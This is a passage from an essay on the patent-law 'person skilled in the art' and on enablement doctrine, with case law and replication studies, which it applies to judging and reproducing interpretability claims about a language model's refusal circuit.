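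The trial judge had discussed the six factors without fixing a level of skill, and the Federal Circuit held that she did not need to fix one. Both sides agreed that their expert witnesses, chemists with extensive backgrounds in sulphur chemistry, had ordinary skill in the field. Before learning of the patented process, both experts had doubted that its general approach would solve the problem. The court treated their disbelief as strong evidence that the invention was not obvious, so much of the evidence about what the hypothetical skilled person would have thought came from the views of two actual chemists.

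In *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?* (2002), Meara complains that the court gave "remarkably little guidance" on its six factors. It is unclear, for example, how the inventor's education should affect the result. According to Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, the same court held in 1985 that the actual inventor's skill is irrelevant, because inventors as a class have something that ordinary workers lack. When courts do define the skilled person, they tend to give a qualification and some years of experience. In a 2013 judgment, for instance, the skilled person was an electrical engineer with at least a bachelor's degree and several years' experience of the relevant kind of circuit.

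### How the skilled person differs from real people

When judging whether an invention is obvious, the law presumes that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, however obscure and in whatever language, though no engineer has read everything in the field. This includes patent applications that were still secret at the time, because patent offices generally don't publish applications until eighteen months after filing. In a 1966 judgment, a court pictured the inventor working in a shop with all the relevant documents hanging on the walls.

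Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen object that courts have never properly justified this presumption, and that real researchers find some kinds of knowledge much more easily than others. Holbrook and Janis defend it. They concede that counting a doctoral thesis available only in a German library may seem unfair, but say that otherwise every case would involve an expensive argument about which documents a reasonable search would have found. They also fear that a less informed skilled person would let people patent trivial steps. The presumption does not cover documents from unrelated fields.

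The skilled person's imagination is much more modest. In 1985 the Federal Circuit described someone who follows conventional wisdom and does not set out to innovate. The Supreme Court allowed more creativity in *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), an obviousness case, describing "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". Some limit on creativity is useful because the obviousness test is supposed to identify inventions that would have appeared without the incentive of a patent. But this limit is hard to match to real people. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen note that most workers in biotechnology have doctorates and are capable of inventing, and that courts have never tried to define a measurable difference between them and inventors.

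The skilled person is sometimes a team. A US court accepted in 1968 that, for enablement, the skilled person can combine specialists from different disciplines if making and using the invention takes all of them. English courts also accept that a patent may address a team. This is realistic in that many products need a team, but it assumes that the members, such as a chemist and a programmer, never misunderstand each other.

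### One skilled person or several

US courts generally use the same skilled person for obviousness and enablement, although the statute refers to "a person having ordinary skill" for obviousness (section 103) and "any person skilled in the art" for enablement (section 112). Golden (2024), in *The Patent Act and the Artisan Perspective*, shows that "any" could have two opposite meanings. If it means "at least one, no matter which", a specification is good enough even when only the best people in the field can follow it. If it means "whichever one you choose", even the least skilled must be able to follow it. Golden prefers the more demanding reading, because the public gains little security from a description that only an elite can use.

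Courts must also decide which field the skilled person belongs to. *In re Grout* (1967), which Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen cite, concerned hinges for beehives. Beekeepers would use the hinges, but the court held that the skilled person for obviousness was someone skilled in fasteners. The choice matters because a fastener designer may consider a hinge routine even if it seems ingenious to a beekeeper.

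Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen would go further and define different skilled persons for different purposes. They propose judging obviousness from the perspective of an active researcher who has both written knowledge and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up from colleagues and seldom write down. They propose judging enablement from the perspective of a user of the invention who relies almost entirely on written knowledge. This reader would be worse at filling gaps, so inventors would have to write fuller specifications. One option they offer for interpreting patent claims is someone who can read and translate technical results but cannot carry out the experiments.

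Holbrook and Janis reply that science does not divide into people who innovate and people who only reproduce others' work, since researchers often repeat an experiment to build on it. They see no reason why the reader of a specification should be unable to fill a gap. They also doubt that a jury could keep two slightly different imaginary people apart in the same trial. Removing tacit knowledge from the enablement reader, they add, means deciding that inventors should disclose more, and that decision needs its own defence. For interpreting patent claims and deciding infringement, which involve much legal work, they would replace the skilled person with a "reasonable competitor" who understands the law and the market.

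Golden finds it hard to reconcile section 112 with a reader who is only a user, because the section requires the specification to enable people to *make* the invention as well as use it. Makers who can follow the specification have commercial reasons to teach their customers what they need to know. Describing manufacture to people who will never manufacture anything would lengthen specifications for little benefit. Congress has also brought the tests for obviousness and enablement closer together. Courts used to judge obviousness at the date of invention and enablement at the later date of filing, but for applications filed since March 2013 the filing date generally governs both.

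European critics have a different complaint. *AI innovation and a ‘person skilled in the art’* (2025), a journal editorial, repeats a charge its authors first made in 2024 that the skilled person is a "donkey" for judging inventive step, the European counterpart of non-obviousness, and a "genius" for judging whether the disclosure is clear and complete. Both exaggerations favour the applicant, because a donkey finds few inventions obvious and a genius can work from a poor description. The American proposal for separate figures would have the opposite effect on both questions, making patents harder to get.

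Using the same skilled person to judge both disclosure and obviousness limits both kinds of manipulation. A patent owner who argues that workers in the field are skilled enough to follow a brief description must accept that more inventions will be obvious to them. This is a better reason for using a single figure than the convenience of juries, although using one only helps if courts examine who the skilled person is.

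### What 7,053 court opinions show

Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen studied whether they do. They searched a public database of US court documents for opinions containing the word "patent" and a phrase such as "skilled in the art", and found 7,053. Trained coders read a random sample of 690, including 367 from appeals courts. A second person coded 200 of the cases as a check, and the two sets of answers agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

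More than half of the 690 opinions mentioned the skilled person in connection with obviousness, and a quarter did so when interpreting patent claims. Just over 35 per cent referred to the skilled person on more than one legal question. Among the opinions that dealt with both obviousness and enablement, the researchers found none that explicitly distinguished between the two standards.

They coded 500 opinions for how deeply the court had engaged with the skilled person, and 318 contained at least one relevant holding. They classed an opinion as shallow if it gave little or no reasoning or evidence, as when one court simply declared itself satisfied that a skilled person could prepare the drug interferon from the patent. Moderate opinions gave limited support, such as a dictionary definition of a technical term. Deep opinions supported their holdings thoroughly, with evidence and reasoning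 about what the skilled person would know or do. The great majority of opinions were shallow. No more than 3 per cent were deep at either trial or appeal level, and a further 12 per cent of trial opinions and 6 per cent of appeal opinions were moderate.

The six factors from 1983 hardly appeared. Even the most common, the type of problems in the field, came up in only about 4 per cent of the opinions with a relevant holding. A comparison of 580 opinions showed no significant relationship between how distant an invention's combined fields were and how much care courts took. One might expect more care when the fields are distant, because it is then less clear whose skill matters.

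They also examined whether *KSR* had changed matters, since commentators had expected it to make the skilled person much more important. There were too many opinions to read, so the researchers counted phrases about the skilled person. The average rose by about 16 per cent, from 1.45 per thousand words in the five years before the judgment to 1.68 in the five years after. Two Supreme Court judgments that emphasised the skilled person's perspective, in 2014 and 2015, made no significant difference.

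This is good evidence that courts rarely explain who the skilled person is or how they know what that person would do. Without an explanation, inventors and later courts cannot learn from a holding how to define the skilled person in their own case. The evidence that the skilled person makes little difference to outcomes is much weaker. Holbrook and Janis imagine a court that sifts through extensive conflicting evidence about the skilled person but reports its conclusion in a sentence or two, and the coders would probably have marked that opinion as shallow.

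Golden suspects that much of the silence about the skilled person comes from the parties. Lawyers have limited pages and court time, and they may do better with documents from the prior art than with arguments about an imaginary person's abilities. They often agree on the level of skill, or tell the court that their disagreement makes no difference. They did so in *Environmental Designs*, where the matter takes up only two paragraphs of the appeal judgment. The low rate of appeals on the issue is consistent with this explanation: the parties contested the lower court's treatment of the skilled person in only 11 of the 101 appeals whose briefs the researchers read.

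Counting phrases is a cruder method than reading, and the counts correlated only moderately with the coders' judgments of depth (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). The small rise after *KSR* might mean that judges were thinking harder about the skilled person, or that they were quoting *KSR* more often. Court opinions also can't establish whether the skilled person affects results, because they don't record how the same cases would have ended if that person had been defined differently.

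Some scholars would not want courts to do more. In *Rethinking the PHOSITA in Patent Litigation*, Reilly (2016) questions the trend towards relying more heavily on the skilled person. He attributes the trend to a wish to decide cases as accurately as possible on their technical merits. Golden identifies a practical difficulty with defining the skilled person in more detail. A court might decide that this person has a degree in mechanical engineering and four years' experience of designing ploughs, but a judge who has never designed a plough still wouldn't know what such a person would find easy.

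### A skilled reader for one interpretability claim

A definition of the skilled reader for interpretability would therefore need to list what the reader knows and can do, as well as the reader's qualifications. The definition below is the author's own, and no court, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

The interpretability claim is about the refusal circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found using questions about Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan. Suppose a developer words it broadly: "Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and answers only when the subject of the question activates its features for familiar things." The reader has to predict from the written account alone how the model will respond to new questions and how changing particular features will affect its responses. The six factors might then apply as follows.

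| Factor | In the case of the refusal circuit | What the reader knows or can do |
|---|---|---|
| Education of the inventor | Specialists at the model's developer wrote the explanation | Has less expertise than they do, and none of their unwritten know-how |
| Type of problems in the field | Feature labels can be wrong, and some interventions work only at unusual strength | Treats labels as hypotheses and can judge the strength of an intervention |
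| Earlier solutions | Sparse autoencoders, ablation, swapping one feature for another | Understands these methods without an introduction |
| Speed of innovation | New methods can appear within months | Knows the methods available on a stated date |
| Sophistication of the technology | The researchers used 30 million features and a substitute for part of the model | Can read a circuit diagram and knows that it is simplified |
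| Education of people in the field | There is no licence or standard degree | Has practical experience, with or without a particular degree |

Adapted to interpretability, the skilled person is a reader who has worked with language models for perhaps two years and has used feature-finding tools on several of them. The two years are a guess, and a real standard would need a survey of people who do this work. It seems sensible to limit the reader's knowledge to publications that a competent person could reasonably have found. If the reader were presumed to know everything ever published, a developer could leave out a necessary step because an obscure blog post had once described it. The reader should be creative enough to choose a sensible baseline for an ablation, but should not have to discover a missing part of the circuit.

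This description makes the reader a circuits specialist of ordinary ability. Other choices of reader are also defensible and could change the verdict on the same written account. The verdicts below are untested predictions.

A general machine-learning engineer, who trains and deploys models but has never traced a circuit, could probably predict that the model will answer questions about a famous athlete and decline those about an unknown one. The engineer would do much worse on the interventions, and would struggle to say whether the need for unusually strong ones is a common limitation of such experiments or a serious problem for the explanation. The account is probably inadequate for this reader, and the remedy would be an introduction to the methods. A developer could object, as Holbrook and Janis do on behalf of inventors, that such introductions are available elsewhere.

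The circuits specialist would probably find the account adequate, at least for names of people. The specialist could find a suitable intervention strength by routine trial and error, and would recognise that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism. But a specialist may fill gaps in the account from experience without noticing them. This is the "genius" problem from European patent law, and it is why the American proposal gives the enablement reader so little tacit knowledge. If only people who could almost have written an explanation can use it, their success is weak evidence that it is well written.

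Now suppose the reader is a team made up of the same specialist, an auditor and a pharmacist. The developer's wording covers questions about medicines as well as people, so the pharmacist's knowledge is relevant. The pharmacist knows that some medicines with different uses have similar names, such as Celebrex, a painkiller, and Celexa, an antidepressant. The team would want to predict whether an obscure drug's name activates the model's familiarity features because it resembles the name of a well-known drug. An account based on athletes and an AI researcher gives them little basis for predicting this. They would probably judge it inadequate for the interpretability claim as worded, even if they understood every page. The developer could test the names of medicines or limit the claim to people.

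Patent courts usually have to infer what the skilled person could do, but an experimenter could test these predictions by recruiting people who fit each description and measuring explanation utility separately for each group. When testing a team, the experimenter should also record how much the members have to teach one another. If the specialist spends a day explaining features to the pharmacist, the written account was not enough on its own, and that lesson has become part of the explanation.

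### Who would choose the reader

Who chooses the reader matters because the choice can change the verdict. In US patent law, Congress chose the words that describe the skilled person, judges interpret them, and the parties to a case provide evidence about the level of skill or agree on it. Holbrook and Janis suggest that the US Patent and Trademark Office might be better placed than the courts to develop the concept, because it has technical expertise and sees applications first. It could do this through formal rules or its appeal board's decisions, which might influence the courts but would not bind them.

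The board's decision in *Axionics v. Medtronic* (2021), offered as a model, examined the skilled person in detail. The parties disagreed over whether the specification or the patent claims should define this person, and the board chose the specification. The same question arises for the refusal circuit. The written account describes many features and interventions, which suggests a circuits specialist, but the interpretability claim extends to medicines, which suggests a team that includes a pharmacist.

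For interpretability, the claim seems a better guide than the technical account to whose understanding should count, although the board chose otherwise for patents. Regulators and customers will rely on what the developer claims about the model, and many of them will never read the technical account. If the account determined the reader, the developer could also get a more expert and more forgiving reader by writing in a more specialised way.

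The developer should not choose the reader, for the same reason that a bank should not decide what its rejected customers need to know. When a company makes interpretability claims to meet a legal requirement, a legislature could name the reader's role, as the EU's AI Act does with deployers, and a technical body could set how much that reader is assumed to know and revise it as methods change. For research papers, journals and conferences could ask authors to state their intended reader and let reviewers challenge the choice.

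A developer and its auditor could also agree on a reader, as the parties did in *Environmental Designs*. But those parties were opponents, so each had a reason to object to a level of skill that favoured the other. An auditor who depends on the developer for payment and access has less reason to object, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the reader was suitable.

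## Enablement and the limit of reasonable experimentation

Readers of a patent nearly always have to work some things out. The specification for a new wood glue might not give the best drying time for every kind of timber, but a carpenter could find it in an afternoon. Enablement law limits how much of this work inventors may leave to the skilled person, and the limit depends partly on how broad the patent's claims are.

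### The statutory test

Section 112 of the US Patent Act requires inventors to describe their invention, and how to make and use it, in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable any person skilled in the field to make and use it too. The section does not mention experiments. The limit on them comes from *Minerals Separation v. Hyde*, a 1916 case in which the Supreme Court asked whether the experimentation needed to practise an invention was unreasonable. The USPTO still tells patent examiners to ask this question, in a chapter of their manual called *The Enablement Requirement*.

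Inventors may leave out anything already well known in the field, and according to the manual, they preferably should. They don't need to have a product ready to sell, or even to have built the invention. In 1987 the Federal Circuit held that an examiner could not reject an application for a light amplifier merely because nobody had yet built one.

However, the specification must be good enough on the day the inventor files it. A later publication cannot fill a gap in it. According to the manual, the same specification might fail if filed in 1990 and pass if filed in 1996, because the skilled person would know more by then.

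An examiner must give reasons for doubting that a patent specification is enabling before the applicant has to show that it probably is. After the patent is granted, anyone who challenges it in court must meet a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence. A court can therefore uphold a patent without finding that a skilled person could follow it.

### The eight Wands factors

Courts use eight factors from *In re Wands* (1988) to decide whether experimentation is reasonable. The inventors in that case claimed a method of detecting hepatitis B with monoclonal antibodies, which are identical antibodies produced by a single line of cells. To obtain a suitable antibody, scientists made many cell lines and tested each one. The patent office thought this left too much work to the reader.

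The Federal Circuit disagreed. Scientists in the field were highly skilled and expected to do this sort of screening, the methods were well known, and the specification gave considerable guidance. The inventors had also carried out the whole procedure three times and found at least one suitable antibody each time.

| Factor | What it measures | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the patent claims | How many versions of the invention the owner would control | Broader patent claims require more disclosure |
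| Nature of the invention | What the invention is and which field it belongs to | Provides the background for judging the other factors |
| State of the prior art | What people in the field knew at the time of filing | The more they knew, the less the inventor must explain |
| Level of ordinary skill | What the skilled person can do without help | More skill reduces the need for instruction |
| Predictability of the field | Whether the skilled person can foresee the effect of a change | Less predictable fields require more disclosure |
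| Direction from the inventor | How specifically the specification guides the reader | More guidance favours the inventor and can justify longer experiments |
| Working examples | Whether the inventor has carried out versions of the invention | Examples help, especially in unpredictable fields, but their absence is not fatal on its own |
| Quantity of experimentation | How much work remains for the reader | More work counts against the inventor, unless it is routine |

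How much an example can prove depends largely on how predictable the field is. In mechanical and electrical engineering, one example may be enough to support a broad patent claim, because an engineer can usually foresee what will happen if a lever is longer or a current is stronger. In chemistry and biology, one example usually isn't enough. In *Enzo Biochem v. Calgene* (1999), the inventor had used a technique to control three genes in the bacterium *E. coli* and claimed its use in a broad range of organisms. The field was highly unpredictable, and the inventor's own attempts to control other genes had sometimes failed. The Federal Circuit held that the specification was only an "invitation" to experiment on other organisms.

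The amount of work does not by itself determine whether experimentation is undue. In *United States v. Telectronics* (1988), the specification described one type of electrode and a method for working out the right dose of electricity. The necessary studies would have cost about $50,000 and taken six to twelve months, but the Federal Circuit held that the time and expense alone did not make them undue. By contrast, an applicant in a 1977 case claimed a method of mending broken bones with "sufficient" ultrasound, and the specification failed because it did not explain how to choose the intensity, frequency or duration.

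The factors have no fixed weights, and examiners must consider the evidence on all of them before rejecting an application. This flexibility lets courts use the same test for inventions as different as adhesives and genes, but it makes results hard to predict. In *Wands*, the patent office and the court agreed on the facts but reached opposite conclusions.

### Amgen v. Sanofi

In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how much disclosure a very broad patent claim requires. Both companies sold antibodies that lower LDL, or "bad", cholesterol. The body uses receptors to remove LDL from the blood, and a protein called PCSK9 interferes with them. The antibodies attach to a particular spot on PCSK9 and stop it from binding to the receptors.

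Fraser explains in *Supreme Court rules invalid Amgen's patent on cholesterol-lowering drug* that each company had a patent on its own antibody, identified by its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Those patents were not in dispute. Amgen also had two broader patents on every antibody that attached to the same spot on PCSK9 and blocked it from binding to the receptors. These claims were "functional", meaning they defined the antibodies by what they did, not by their structure. They potentially covered millions of antibodies, and Amgen sued Sanofi for infringing them.

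Amgen's specification gave the sequences of 26 antibodies and two methods for finding others, which the Fed Circuit Blog describes. Under what Amgen called the "roadmap", scientists would generate a range of antibodies and test which ones attached to PCSK9, then which of those attached to the right spot, and finally which of those blocked the receptors. Under "conservative substitution", they would start with an antibody known to work, replace some of its amino acids with similar ones, and test whether the result still worked.

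The Court unanimously held the broader patents invalid. It accepted that Amgen had enabled the 26 antibodies, but called the two methods "little more than two research assignments". According to a passage quoted by BioWorld, the roadmap merely described "Amgen's own trial-and-error method for finding functional antibodies". Conservative substitution had a similar weakness because scientists still had to test each altered antibody to see whether it worked.

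The Court summarised its rule as "the more one claims, the more one must enable", and applied it using cases about much older technologies. The USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024) describe three of these cases. Samuel Morse tried to claim all forms of telegraphic communication, Sawyer and Man claimed all fibrous and textile materials for use in electric lamps, and a glue company claimed every starch glue that worked as well as animal glue. The guidelines conclude that the rule applies to every field of technology.

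The rule doesn't require instructions for every version, or "embodiment", of an invention. A few examples may be enough if the specification also identifies a general quality that makes the whole class suitable. Suppose Amgen had discovered a short sequence that made any antibody containing it block PCSK9. Scientists could then have designed working antibodies without screening large numbers of failures, and Amgen would have had a much better case for claiming all antibodies with that sequence.

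Amgen argued that the Federal Circuit had wrongly considered how long it would take to make every antibody in the class. The Supreme Court agreed that the total time was not the right measure, but doubted that the Federal Circuit had used it. Amgen also warned that the decision would reduce the incentive to make breakthroughs. This argument has some merit, since a US court acknowledged in 1976 that patent claims limited to what an inventor has already found to work may not protect the inventor adequately. But Amgen's broader patents would have let it stop Sanofi from selling an antibody on which Sanofi held its own patent. The Court replied that Congress had already balanced these interests and included the enablement requirement.

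*Amgen* is harder to reconcile with *Wands*, because scientists had to screen antibodies in both cases. The Federal Circuit says the cases differ on their facts and that *Amgen* left the eight factors intact. One plausible distinction is that readers of the patent in *Wands* needed a suitable antibody to carry out a test, and the usual procedure reliably produced one, whereas Amgen claimed the antibodies themselves, including ones nobody had yet made. This distinction still leaves many cases uncertain, because courts have not set a number of failed candidates at which screening becomes unreasonable.

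The same principle applies to numerical ranges. In *Medytox v. Galderma* (2023), the proposed claim covered a botulinum toxin treatment with a patient response rate of at least 50 per cent, which the Federal Circuit read as a range from 50 to 100 per cent. The specification contained at most three examples above 50 per cent, and the patent office's appeal board found that a skilled person could not get above 62 per cent without undue experimentation. The claim failed because the inventors claimed the whole range but showed readers how to reach only the bottom of it.

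### Embodiments that do not work

A broad patent claim will often cover some versions of an invention that don't work, but this doesn't necessarily make the patent invalid. According to the USPTO, the test is whether a skilled person could tell, with no more effort than is normal in the field, which versions would work. In one case, the applicant had described many working versions and one that failed, and the court did not object to the failure. But a significant number of failures can invalidate a patent if identifying them takes undue experimentation.

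In July 2026, the Federal Circuit applied this rule to two patents on treating lung cancer that resisted two existing drugs. Those drugs attach temporarily to a receptor that promotes the growth of cancer cells, and the inventors proposed using drugs that attach to it permanently. The claims covered giving a patient a daily "unit dosage" of any drug that attached permanently at certain places. The patents defined a unit dosage as an amount calculated to produce the desired therapeutic effect.

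A jury found that AstraZeneca had infringed the patents by selling its drug Tagrisso, and awarded Wyeth $107.5 million. The trial judge overturned the verdict because no reasonable jury could have found the patents enabling. *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (Lourie, 2026) upheld this decision.

The specification named three drugs and reported experiments on cells in the laboratory, but did not explain how to get from those results to a dose for a patient. It suggested a total daily dose of about 1 to 1,000 milligrams, preferably 2 to 500. At trial, AstraZeneca presented evidence that, for two of the three drugs, patients could not tolerate any effective dose in these ranges. Wyeth did not rebut this evidence, and its experts agreed with much of it. One inventor accepted that the concentrations in the patents were five times higher than doctors could give patients.

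Wyeth objected that drug regulators, not patent courts, should decide whether a drug is safe. Lourie agreed that the patents did not have to meet regulatory safety standards. But the patent claims required a dose that doctors could give patients daily, and the specification did not help readers distinguish usable doses from toxic ones. The toxic doses weighed "heavily" against Wyeth, though they did not decide the case by themselves.

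The specification also stated that a skilled person would know the effective dose for each patient, while describing doses as "peculiar to each individual". That suggested dosing was a difficult problem the inventors had left to the reader. Patent owners typically stress how unpredictable dosing is when they argue against obviousness, as Helm and Murray note in *Fed. Circ. In July* (2026), so calling it routine also weakens their own case on that issue.

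The ruling does not require every patent on a medical treatment to include a clinical trial. Lourie recognised that inventors commonly claim treatments with a range of doses and no clinical data. Wyeth had limited its claims to doses for patients, perhaps because of similar earlier inventions, so it had to enable what it had claimed. Three months earlier, in *Teva v. Eli Lilly*, the same court had reversed a similar judgment against a patent owner. National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Finds Method-of-Treatment Claims Including In Vivo Dosing Limitations* (2026) calls it a "mirror-image case". *Teva* concerned the use of a class of antibodies, and Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Breathes New Life into Methods Claiming Use of an Antibody* (2026) describes it as good news for owners of such patents. Inventors who cannot enable a whole class of antibodies may therefore still be able to patent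 a way of using it.

### Why prior art has to enable less

US courts require much less of a document when it is used as prior art, to show that someone else's invention was not new. The Federal Circuit explained why in *Agilent v. Synthego* (2025), which concerned CRISPR gene editing. CRISPR uses molecules called guide RNAs to find the right place in a cell's DNA. Agilent had patented guide RNAs with chemical modifications that made them more stable. Synthego argued that a 2014 publication by the company Pioneer Hi-Bred had already described such molecules.

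Agilent replied that the publication was only a research plan. It contained no working examples and listed many sequences that did not function, and CRISPR was still a young technology in 2014. Agilent cited *Amgen* and argued that a skilled person could not have found a working version without undue experimentation.

IP Update's *CRISPR Clarity* (2025) reports that the court upheld the patent office's decision against Agilent. Prior art has to enable only one embodiment within the patent claim. The modifications were well known and chemists had established methods for making them, so a skilled person could have made at least one guide RNA that worked, even though many others would fail. According to Donovan, Sharmeen and Dowling (2025), in *Enablement Standard Insights From Fed. Circ. Agilent Ruling*, the law also presumes that prior art is enabling, so the patent owner has to rebut that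 presumption. Synthego has since welcomed a Supreme Court order that made the result final.

The court gave two reasons for the difference. First, section 112 requires a patent's specification to enable people to "make and use" the invention, while section 102, which deals with novelty, does not. Second, unlike section 102, section 112 is meant to prevent inventors from claiming more than they have taught. Someone who published earlier isn't asking for control over anything, so the court has no reason to ask whether the publication teaches a whole class.

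Suppose an inventor claims a class of 1,000 molecules, and an older article shows how to make one of them. The article defeats the claim because a patent on all 1,000 would take away something the public already had. But a patent application for all 1,000 with the same text as the article might well have failed. The same text can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for the other, even though its reader has the same skills in both cases.

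A similar distinction would be useful for interpretability, although this extension is the author's own. An auditor who wants to refute the claim "this model always declines when it does not know the answer" needs to describe only one failure that others can reproduce, such as the paper wrongly attributed to Andrej Karpathy. A developer who wants to establish the claim has to support it for every kind of question it covers. If both had to meet the developer's standard, the auditor could not report the failure until she had explained the model's refusals in general.

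### Whether real readers can follow patents

Courts apply all these rules to an imaginary reader. There is less evidence about whether real scientists can make an invention from its patent, and most of it is indirect.

In *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, Ouellette (2012) surveyed nanotechnology researchers. According to her summary on IPWatchdog, a website about patents, 64 per cent of the 211 respondents had read patents. Among those who read them for scientific information, 60 per cent had found something useful. But only 38 per cent of patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible.

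These results suggest that patents can be useful to scientists without being complete. Some respondents used them to learn how others had approached a problem or to avoid a dead end. One trusted patents more than scientific papers, saying that academic authors "purposely remove essential steps". Ouellette and some former colleagues also examined individual nanotechnology patents. They found technical information that was not in the scientific literature, but many of the patents lacked details they thought necessary to reproduce the invention.

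The 38 per cent figure does not measure how many patents fail the legal test. About 135 of the respondents had read patents, so even if all of them answered and were a random sample, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. More importantly, they gave opinions about patents in general and did not try to make anything. Some may have read outside their speciality. Others may have called a patent irreproducible because it left them several months of work, which the law might consider reasonable.

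A later survey by Ouellette, published in 2017, covered more fields and asked more specifically whether researchers thought they could recreate the invention in the most recent patent they had read in their field. According to Freilich's *Irreplicable Patents*, fewer than 45 per cent in any field said yes. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was peculiar to nanotechnology. But the survey still measures researchers' confidence, and they can be wrong about what they could do in a laboratory.

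Freilich instead examined the experiments themselves. In a draft dated January 2019, she describes a random sample of 500 pre-clinical experiments, those done before any trials in people, from life-science patents and patent applications. She scored them using a checklist from the journal *Nature*. Its items include whether the researchers reported how many animals or samples they used, whether they assigned treatments at random, and whether they used blinding, so that the people assessing the results did not know which subjects had received the treatment. She then compared the scores with those from earlier studies of scientific papers.

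| Feature of the experiment | Patents and applications | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the sample size | 62% | More than 70% |
| Assigned treatments at random | 12% | About 15% |
| Used blinding | 4% | About 20% |
| Included any statistical analysis | 63% | More than 90% |

The figures for papers are approximate because they come from several studies with somewhat different results. Only 2 per cent of the experiments in patents included replicate studies, and Freilich had no comparable figure for papers. Patents did worse than papers on all four measures in the table, although the difference in randomisation was small.

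Freilich's measure is a proxy for replicability, based on the idea that results are less reliable when researchers omit basic precautions. She did not repeat any of the experiments. Scientists who have tried to repeat pre-clinical experiments from respected journals have reported failure rates as high as 90 per cent. Freilich reasons that if the experiments in patents are no better designed than those in journals, they probably fail to replicate about as often.

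This reasoning may be flawed, because a careful experiment can look careless in a patent if the lawyer who wrote it left out the details. Freilich tested this in three ways. Patents on drugs that regulators approved scored better than patents on products that never reached the market. Scores were related to the institution that filed the patent, but not to the law firm that wrote it. When the same scientists described experiments in both patents and papers, the scores were very similar. These checks make it more likely that the scores reflect the quality of the experiments and not just the way lawyers describe them.

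Freilich concludes that most patented inventions probably do not work, but her evidence does not show how many fail. An unblinded experiment can still give the right result. An experiment can also fail to replicate even though the specification is good enough for someone to make and use the invention. For example, a chemist might easily produce a new compound from a patent and find that it shrinks tumours in mice less than the inventor reported. If the compound still has some useful effect, the patent may be valid.

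A patent based on a false result can still do harm. Freilich imagines an inventor who patents a drug because it appears to treat cancer in mice. The result is wrong, and somebody else then discovers that the drug treats HIV. If the patent covers every use of the drug, the second inventor needs permission from the first, whose only contribution was a mistaken experiment. A court might declare the patent invalid, but that would take time and money.

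### Whether enablement law discourages replication

Sherkow (2017), in *Patent Law's Reproducibility Paradox*, argues that the enablement requirement can discourage reliable experiments, even though a patent based on a false result may be invalid. Patent law limits how long inventors can wait before applying, so drug companies apply early, often with little data. Courts have been inconsistent about whether evidence gathered after the application can show that a specification was enabling, so a company that repeats its experiment may gain nothing for its patent. Sherkow thinks this encourages companies to do the minimum needed to get a patent, and then to design clinical trials around the uses it covers.

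Sherkow considers the patents on four successful drugs irreproducible. Later research contradicted the data on Prempro, a hormone treatment, and failed to reproduce the reported effects of Xigris, a treatment for severe sepsis. The patent on Plavix, a drug that prevents blood clots, covered more patients or conditions than the evidence justified, and the cancer drug Avastin had only a small effect. These examples show that companies can obtain valuable patents using weak evidence. But Sherkow chose them to illustrate his argument, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is or how much of it enablement law causes.

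A good reply to Sherkow is that scientific journals also have a serious replication problem, even though their authors do not have to satisfy the enablement requirement. Pressure to publish and the cost of repeating experiments could explain much of the problem in both patents and journals. The emphasis on the filing date also has a purpose, because if later research could repair an inadequate specification, a company could patent a guess and wait for others to make it work. Freilich adds that delaying patents until inventors were confident in their results would be prohibitively expensive.

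The law also allows more use of later evidence than Sherkow's argument might suggest. According to the USPTO, an applicant may submit new experiments to show that the invention works, as long as the experiments followed the original specification and used only what was well known at the time of filing. Later evidence can also count against a patent. In a 1993 case about vaccines, the Federal Circuit relied on an article published five years after the application to show that the field had been too unpredictable for such a broad patent claim. Sherkow mainly proposes that courts consider later evidence for what it shows about the invention at the time of filing, which they already do in some cases.

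*Wyeth* is a recent example, and it shows a difficulty with the proposal. Part of the evidence against the patents was a 2008 paper in which the inventors had warned that the concentrations used in the laboratory might be too toxic for patients. Publishing this useful finding later helped a competitor defeat their patents. If courts give more weight to later evidence, competitors will have more reason to repeat an inventor's experiments, but patent owners will have more reason not to publish, or even run, studies that might go badly. Competitors also face a legal obstacle, because making a patented invention to test it may infringe the patent.

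Freilich therefore wants the law to state clearly that replication attempts are not infringement. She also proposes attaching later results to patents, so that readers learn if an experiment failed. Ouellette suggests requiring patent owners to answer questions from skilled researchers trying in good faith to reproduce an invention. This would help with missing details, which are probably easier to fix than false results.

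Ouellette has also proposed testing directly what readers can do. Programmers, such as computer science students, would receive fictitious software patents with different amounts of disclosure and try to write the programs described. Researchers would compare how long the programmers took and how well their programs ran. With a time limit based on what is normal in the field, the experiment would come close to a real test of enablement. A specification would pass if most programmers of ordinary skill could produce a working program within the limit. For a broad claim, they would have to succeed on several different versions of the program.

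## Reproducing a mechanistic explanation of a model

Ouellette's proposed test for software patents would be easy to adapt to interpretability. Researchers would receive the written account of a circuit and try to find it again without help from its discoverers. No court or standards body requires this, and the standard described here is the author's own extension of enablement law.

### What the skilled reader must be able to do

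A skilled reader with access to the model would have to find the same features or circuit from the written account and get the same effects by intervening on them, much as a skilled reader of a patent must be able to make and use the invention. The effects would have to appear across the whole scope of the interpretability claim, and reproducing them should take only reasonable experimentation.

"The same" needs a number, because two analyses rarely agree exactly. For circuits, the usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

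*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, their Jaccard index is 15/25, or 0.6. For features, researchers compare directions in the model's activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

For interventions, Barez and colleagues propose several scores, including one for necessity:

Necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated / performance of the intact model)

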